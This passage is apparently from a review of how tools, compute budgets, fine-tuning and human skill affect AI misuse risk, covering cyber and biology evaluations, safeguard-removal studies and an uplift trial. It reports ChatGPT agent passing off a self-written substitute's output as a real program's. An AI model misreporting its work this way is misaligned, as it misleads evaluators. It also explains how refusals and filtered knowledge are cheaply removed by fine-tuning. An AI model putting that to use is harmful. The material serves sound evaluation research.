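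Google has since used much larger scaffolds. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. One agent maps the software, others find where outside input enters it and propose possible flaws, and several more argue over each proposal. During an investigation into stolen source code, the pipeline found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. The agents checked their conclusions against rules written by Mandiant's consultants, a person reviewed the plan before the search began, and consultants reproduced every flaw before counting it. The result therefore reflects the combined work of the models, the scaffold and the experts. To measure the scaffold's effect, Mandiant would also need to run the same models and experts without it.

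### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 23 points on a test of memory errors is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the computing used to train a model as a common unit. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 40% on a test, and 55% once it has a calculator. If a similar model would need training computing of C′ to score 55% without the calculator, then:

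compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is eight times C, the calculator improves performance on that test as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would. The definition assumes that both models make the best use of their training compute.

Davidson and colleagues did not run experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and usually obtained a minimum figure. For example, researchers had trained a model called Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. (Toolformer's improvement includes the extra training as well as the tools, and the same is true of models trained to use a browser.)

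Most of the improvements surveyed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The estimates ranged from about 5, for fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, to more than 3,900, for training a model to follow instructions. The higher figure applied only to following instructions, and the same training produced no gain on many other language tests.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
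|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompt to reason step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold for programming | more than 10 | none | about 80 times higher |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The cost columns matter for misuse because they show who could make these improvements. Very few organisations can afford to train a model with 20 times as much computing, but many more can afford to adapt an existing model for a fraction of a percent of its training cost. A developer that tests only the plain model may therefore release one that outsiders can cheaply improve to a level the developer expected only from a much larger model.

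A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, but that much training would also improve most of the model's other skills. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and did not measure how the gains change as models grow. Most of their benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming, so an evaluator could not apply the table's figures to a biological or cyber threat. A tool's benefit also can't be expressed as extra training when the tool supplies something that no amount of training could, such as information published after the training ended.

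### What did a browser and a terminal add to ChatGPT agent?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined a model from the same family as o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, with web research, a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and access to users' other applications. OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025), which under its safety policy means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It said it took the precaution because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, this one was slightly better, and several small improvements could together cross it.

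The tests do not support reading the decision as proof that tools made a safe model dangerous. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a system from five months earlier, built on an early version of o3, that could already search the internet and run Python code. The fairest comparison for the agent is therefore with o3 using a browser, and OpenAI made that comparison on some tests.

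Those tests gave mixed results. OpenAI saw some benefit from browsing on multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, which people usually learn from colleagues or by experience. The agent with a browser scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It outscored the other models on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. Browsing made no difference on a multiple-choice test for research engineers, or on a test of reproducing AI research papers, even though the code from those papers was online.

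SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent separately and found that it did better than o3 on tasks that needed many sources and about as well on others. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the difference would probably be smaller on a broader set. On hard virology questions that were chosen for the same reason but did not emphasise literature search, the agent did no better than o3.

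During SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed unexpectedly and began answering after a single short step, instead of a long series of searches, reasoning and code. Its scores on two other biology tests then fell below o3's. This is weak evidence because SecureBio used only ten questions from each test, but it suggests that a tool adds little if the system does not spend enough steps using it. In another task, the agent failed to install a protein-design program, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's. An evaluator who recorded only that the tool was available would have misread that result.

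A model with a browser can find the answer key to a published test, which raises its score without any improvement in its ability. OpenAI calls this contamination, and its earlier result for o3 with browsing on the protocol questions fell after the company removed more of it. For the same reason, OpenAI focused on results without browsing in its capture-the-flag tests, where the agent did about as well as o3. That makes sense for measuring the model's reasoning, but a real attacker can look things up, and finding a published description of a flaw in real software could be part of an attack. Ideally, an evaluator would leave the browser on and use unpublished tasks.

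The terminal's contribution is unknown because OpenAI did not compare the agent with and without it on the biological tests. SecureBio's agent wrote nearly perfect code for a DNA design task, but there was no matching run without a terminal. Overall, the evidence suggests that browsing helped when the work was finding and combining scattered publications, some of which a patient person with a search engine could also do. Browsing's uplift would come partly from saving time, as experts who tried the agent thought it might cut days of research to minutes.

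### Budgets of 50 million tokens

Tools help little if the evaluation stops before the model has finished using them. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported a joint study of this problem. They said that until late 2025, extra computing rarely changed the results of cyber tests because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models appeared to use larger computing budgets much better.

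In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of their own private sets of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Fifty million tokens is far more than fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI used context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a shorter version so the model can continue, and Irregular did something similar.

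All the models succeeded more often with larger token budgets, and the newer models improved more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

The rise was roughly logarithmic: each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so at the same price per token, an attempt with 25 times the budget would cost less than $1,500. This is expensive for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks many times,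 but an attacker may need only one success.

AISI and Irregular caution that they studied only cyber tasks, had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But they used the same type of scaffold for different models, so the larger gains among newer models are probably due to the models themselves.

### How a budget changes the estimated time horizon

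A larger budget affects long tasks most. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens needed by roughly 1.6 to 2, though with a lot of variation. When every task has the same budget, models therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. An extreme case is AISI's simulated network attack *The Last Ones*, which would take an expert about 20 hours and which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

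The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, a popular summary of AI progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models in AISI's cyber tests, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A reader who saw only the lower figures might therefore underestimate how long a task these models can complete.

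The apparent speed of AI progress also depends partly on how much computing the evaluators allow. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a trend that doubled every eight months at the smaller budget would double every five months at the larger one. The steeper trend is more relevant to well-funded attackers, and the shallower one to people who can afford only short attempts.

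### Results outside cybersecurity

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern held elsewhere, using five benchmarks and three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six models used the same simple scaffold, which compacted the running text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and could submit answers repeatedly. Each model made five attempts per task with feedback on its answers and five without. The feedback was whether each answer was right or, on the medical test, a partial score.

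| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
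| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains at the bottom of the table have different explanations. Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, so most of the benefit had come before the comparison began. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but measures it from 1 million tokens. The HealthBench score barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

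McFadyen and colleagues think that extra computing helps most when a model can use it to search, revise and check its work. A model can test an exploit, see it fail and try something else, but nobody can check medical advice that way from inside a conversation. The benefit of checking was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, where going from the usual budget to the larger one added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right, but 8.3 points when they were not.

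Scores on HealthBench may have levelled off for other reasons, including the scaffold or the AI model that graded the answers. They did rise when models could resubmit, by about 14 points from the first answer to the best, mostly within the first three submissions. That figure counts the best answer in each attempt, even if the model would not have known to choose it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

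This suggests that larger computing budgets are a greater misuse concern in cybersecurity than in tasks that end in a laboratory. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, so a test that reports success to the model is realistic, whereas a laboratory plan can't be checked immediately. This difference is reasonable to expect but not established, because no study here measured biological misuse directly, and a computational part of a biological task might allow automatic checks.

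### Why a score on a rising curve is a lower bound

All ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds on what the same set-ups can do with a higher token limit. Apart from random variation between runs, raising the limit can add successes but cannot remove any. A model that finds the hidden text after 8 million tokens would still succeed under a higher limit, and one that has not found it by 50 million might find it by 60 million.

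This holds when an attempt ends at the first success or when evaluators count the best answer, but not when they count only the last answer, because a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A lower bound on ability is also not a lower bound on risk. Evaluators may have switched off safeguards or supplied feedback that an attacker would not get, and an attacker with a smaller budget would do worse than the final score.

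A flat curve may mean that the model has reached its limit, that it has run out of permitted turns, or that the scaffold has lost important information. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, most unsuccessful attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, long before it had used up its tokens. A scaffold that pushed it towards a new approach might have raised the curve again.

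### Cost per success

Irregular proposed another way to choose a budget and to judge whether an attack is affordable:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In an invented example, attempts with a low computing limit cost $2 on average and 1% succeed, so each success costs $200. A higher limit raises the average cost to $8 and the success rate to 16%, so each success costs $50. With a very high limit, attempts cost $30 on average and 20% succeed, so each success costs $150. The cost per success falls at first because more attempts have time to finish, then rises because most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong.

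AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data for difficult tasks. Irregular's attempts of up to 1,000 turns cost an average of less than $1 for easy tasks and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The dip shows where evaluators get the most successes for their money, but an attacker may be willing to spend beyond that point. In the invented example, a criminal who expects $1 million from one success would hardly care whether it costs $50 or $150, though someone running thousands of small frauds might care a great deal.

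The measure also leaves out much of the cost of an attack, because it covers computing but not the wages of the people who set up the scaffold, check the output or deal with mistakes. It includes the computing cost of failed attempts, but not the risk that they may alert a real company's defenders. If the price of tokens halved, every figure in the example would halve too, even though the model had not improved.

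### Can weaker models catch up?

A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In Naptime, a small model with tools and a clear prompt beat a stronger model without them. But the stronger model gained more once it had the same help, and AISI likewise found that newer models gained more from additional tokens. The advantage of the best models may therefore grow when everyone has a large budget. This matters for policy because restricting the newest models would achieve little if a better scaffold or a larger budget could always make up for a weaker model.

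McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. They counted a question as solved if any attempt got it right. Ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. On all five benchmarks the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An older model can therefore close some of the gap with newer ones by trying many times, if the user can recognise the right answer. It is less likely to catch up on a task that needs one long, connected effort. The comparison used only one scaffold, so it can't show how much a tailored one would help an older model.

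The token budget can even change how models rank. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open-weight models between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer mathematics and science questions. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B came first with 62%, ahead of GPT-OSS 20B with 49%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 95%. Some of the other reversals were too small to be statistically reliable, and some arose because one model wrote more and ran out of space before reaching an answer. Depending on the model and test, models also answered between 3% and 19% of questions correctly at one budget but wrongly at a larger one, even when the researchers excluded answers that had been cut off.

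These were short questions without tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about cyber agents. But AISI found a related irregularity in its own, much longer tests, where newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. If the newest model fails a particular task, an evaluator cannot assume that older models would fail it too.

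## What does fine-tuning add, and can removed knowledge be restored?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, while tools, scaffolds and larger budgets do not. A developer that tests only the version of an open-weight model it is about to publish may be testing a model quite different from the one an attacker will use.

### Willingness, tool skill and knowledge

Further training can make a model more willing to answer, better at using tools, or more knowledgeable. A low score doesn't show which of these is missing. On a set of written questions about biological threats, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After OpenAI trained it further, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

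Evaluators measure willingness by sending harmful requests and counting the refusals. To measure knowledge, they need to ask harmless questions on related subjects, which the model has no reason to refuse, and disconnect the browser so the model can't look up the answers. They can measure skill with tools only by giving the model a task with the tools attached. They should attach the same tools before and after training, because otherwise they can't separate the gain from training from the gain from the tools.

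### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an outsider could make. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One round rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability.

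For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. The training data included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
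|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |

In SecureBio's separate tests, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The original gpt-oss also clearly beat its rivals on the unpublished protocols, so OpenAI's extra training cannot explain all of the fine-tuned model's lead there.

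For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges excluded from training rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of connected steps, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the difference between the two fields. Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so ending refusals could not help there. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and its original training had already covered both skills at length.

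Several other methods also did little. Consensus voting, in which many copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer is used, did not improve the biology scores. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to be chosen. In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, and separately let it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

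Simple repetition was more promising, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching published code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, while one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The estimate and the failures of the other methods both come from a model released in August 2025, and AISI later found that newer models make much better use of extra computing.

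### Why the rivals' scores are too low

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training or tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst case. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 45% on a test and a rival open-weight model that wasn't fine-tuned scores 42%. The new release appears to add 3 points. But if the same fine-tuning would have raised the rival to 48%, gpt-oss adds nothing to what attackers could already achieve on that test. Failing to fine-tune rivals therefore tends to exaggerate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that this risk was small. It also makes open-weight models as a group look less dangerous than they are. OpenAI may not have brought out the full capability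 of gpt-oss either, since its training sets were small and its scaffolds simple, and that would understate the marginal risk.

At least one later release went through a similar test. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran a fine-tuning study to draw out the worst-case capabilities of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, and four independent organisations also tested them. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Other developers may have run such studies without announcing them. Developers measure safety privately and have no obligation to publish the results, according to the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

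### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, on a large body of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Some developers have tried "unlearning", further training meant to erase a subject, but *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found in experiments that fine-tuning could restore much of what unlearning had suppressed.

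O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the knowledge earlier, by filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text. For another, they dropped documents containing terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that contained such terms but were harmless.

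O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The test was seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their abilities in other subjects.

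The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over 10,000 parameter updates. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing methods applied after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened those methods, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology data sets used to pretrain gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Half of a large data set probably still contains most of the important facts.

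Filtering training data also does not seem to stop fine-tuning from making a model willing to produce toxic or harmful content. In the later conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for such content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The suggested reason is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact.

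### Safe alone, capable with retrieval

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another AI model, and asked them in two ways. The closed-book test gave the model only the question, while the open-book test also gave it the abstract containing the answer, as if a search tool had found it. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, much like the unfiltered one.

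Suppose, using invented figures, that the unfiltered model answers 50% of the closed-book questions and the filtered model 30%, but both answer 90% when given the abstract. Filtering makes no difference to the score once the model can retrieve the abstract. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book test would correctly find that the filtered model lacked the knowledge, but might wrongly conclude that a product with web search was safe.

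This result does not measure uplift. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could use it directly, so the model would probably add little. They had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. The open-book test also did not cover finding and combining scattered papers, which browsing had helped ChatGPT agent do.

The researchers also combined filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. None of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A better option for a developer that keeps its weights private is to leave the knowledge out of the model and connect a specialist database only for users it trusts.

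### How cheaply can training put the knowledge back?

In a University of Oxford statement about the study, Casper went too far by saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already had a suitable data set and the skill to use it.

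O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, since anyone equipped for a short fine-tuning run could easily continue it. They think data will be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material could require scarcer expertise. That argument is reasonable for now, but the protection would largely disappear if one capable group published its data.

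Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, but 99% as much on other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

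Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might be higher for a much larger model. For the models tested, however, only the difficulty of obtaining the sequences or doing the training would hold an attacker back.

Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model that had only been filtered. Researchers disagree about what explains such resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo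 and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and argue that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. Developers should therefore report how much training a model withstood, and under which attacks, instead of claiming that the knowledge is permanently gone.

### Compliance multiplied by accuracy

An attacker needs a model that is both willing and knowledgeable. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in one estimate:

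effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is based on a score that multiplies the share of harmful requests a model complies with by the share of knowledge questions it answers correctly. The gap is how much that score rises when someone removes the model's safeguards. A model that complies with 10% of harmful requests and answers 60% of knowledge questions correctly scores 0.06. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score becomes 0.57, and the gap is 0.51. In tests of Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models had larger gaps.

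Dombrowski and colleagues measure compliance on about 1,100 harmful requests, without publishing answers, and accuracy on nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the toolkit takes the option the model gives the highest probability, so a refusal does not count as ignorance. A direct test would ask realistic dangerous questions and check the replies against expert answers, but the researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

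The product is correct only if the model is equally accurate on the requests it accepts and the ones it refuses. Suppose that a model complies with half of all requests and could answer half of them correctly. The product is 25%. If it accepts exactly the requests it can answer, the true rate of useful answers is 50%, and if it accepts only the others, the rate is zero. In general, with compliance *c* and accuracy *a*, the true rate can lie anywhere between these limits:

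the larger of 0 and *c* + *a* − 1 ≤ true rate ≤ the smaller of *c* and *a*

When compliance reaches 100%, both limits equal *a*, so this problem disappears. The figure for the unprotected model is therefore usually more reliable than the one for the protected model. Both figures still assume that a model is as accurate on open-ended dangerous questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones, which is doubtful. Guessing among four choices gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing would show a gap of 0.25 if its compliance rose from zero to 100%.

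A small gap can also reflect missing safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so removing safeguards could hardly raise its score on them. For a model with no effective refusals, the gap would be close to zero. Evaluators should therefore report compliance and accuracy separately, alongside their product.

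### Does training reveal a capability or create one?

If a fine-tuned model does something dangerous, the released model may already have had the ability, or the fine-tuning may have added it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate these cases using a model's "accessible support", meaning everything it can practically produce within a limited budget. In their terms, training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour already within that support more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach.

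Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, *a* and *b*, the best result under that penalty is:

new odds of *a* over *b* = old odds × exp((reward of *a* − reward of *b*) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and that the exponential term is 10,000. Fine-tuning then makes the right answer about 91% likely. Someone who asked the original model 1,000 times would already have had a 63% chance of seeing that answer at least once, so the ability is not new, even though it looks new. If the original probability had been zero, no reward could have raised it.

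Some researchers object that reinforcement learning does discover strategies that no person demonstrated, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Li and Liu agree, but attribute these discoveries to combining rewards with search, tools or new information. They also reject the view that training on examples can only teach a model to imitate, since the examples may come from a stronger model or a long search and contain things the original model would never have produced.

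On this account, ending gpt-oss's refusals was mostly elicitation, while fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing biology is closer to creation. Many cases will be less clear, because accessible support depends on the budget. An answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is accessible to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts, but not to one who can make only ten. Li and Liu accept that the boundary moves with the budget and offer no single method for measuring it.

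The dispute matters when someone must decide how much risk to attribute to a release. In a hypothetical case, attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with a newly released model that they have fine-tuned. If fine-tuning an older open-weight model in the same way would get them to only 6%, the new release adds 14 percentage points. If it would get them to 19%, the release adds 1 point, and most of the danger comes from the training data and method. An evaluator can measure this difference by fine-tuning both models in the same way, without settling whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or created it. OpenAI's comparison did not include this experiment.

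For an estimate of total risk, the success rate is 20% in either case, but the origin of the ability still affects the total because it affects how many people can obtain it. Many could if they only had to remove refusals, but few could if they needed a rare data set, until somebody shared the data or the finished model.

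## What happens when the missing factor is human skill or a laboratory?

Tools, computing budgets and fine-tuning change what an AI system produces. To cause many kinds of harm, a person must then act on that output, and they may lack the skill or equipment to do so. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result did not show whether a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

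### From a written answer to a finished task

A beginner with perfect welding instructions from a model may still burn a hole in the pipe. To finish the job, the person has to ask the right questions, notice bad advice, choose the materials and carry out each step well enough for the next one to work.

A randomised uplift trial measures whether people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either a model or only ordinary resources, such as search engines, then compare the two groups' success rates. The difference estimates the total effect of model access for those people, tasks and models.

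*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition in which the model works alone. If its plans are as good as those people write with its help, the participants may be doing little more than passing on its work. This check is easy for written plans, but a language model can't do bench work alone unless it controls laboratory equipment.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

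All participants received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

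The five tasks used low-risk materials and together simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary endpoint, set in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus. Four people with AI models and five without them achieved this.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
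|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

A risk ratio of 1 means that both groups succeeded equally often, and every interval in the table includes 1. Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, which is a statistically significant difference. But the result for everyone assigned fell just short of significance, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so their conclusion that the models improved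 performance on this task is slightly too strong.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so a small early lead can persist through the whole sequence. A separate analysis that counted only the furthest step each person reached estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

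### Why nine completions settle so little

Different outcomes for three of the 153 participants could have turned an apparent disadvantage from using models into an apparent gain of almost half. If two more people with models had finished the core tasks, and one fewer without, the success rates would have been 7.8% and 5.3%, and the risk ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.48. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the success rate.

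Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. They would very probably have detected a fivefold increase. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

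*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends stating the largest tolerable effect in advance, then testing whether the data rule it out. This is better than treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. The paper's preferred measure of uplift, success with the model divided by success without it, is less suitable here because the ratio would be infinite if one person with a model had finished and nobody without one had. The paper would treat an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, although one lucky participant could produce it.

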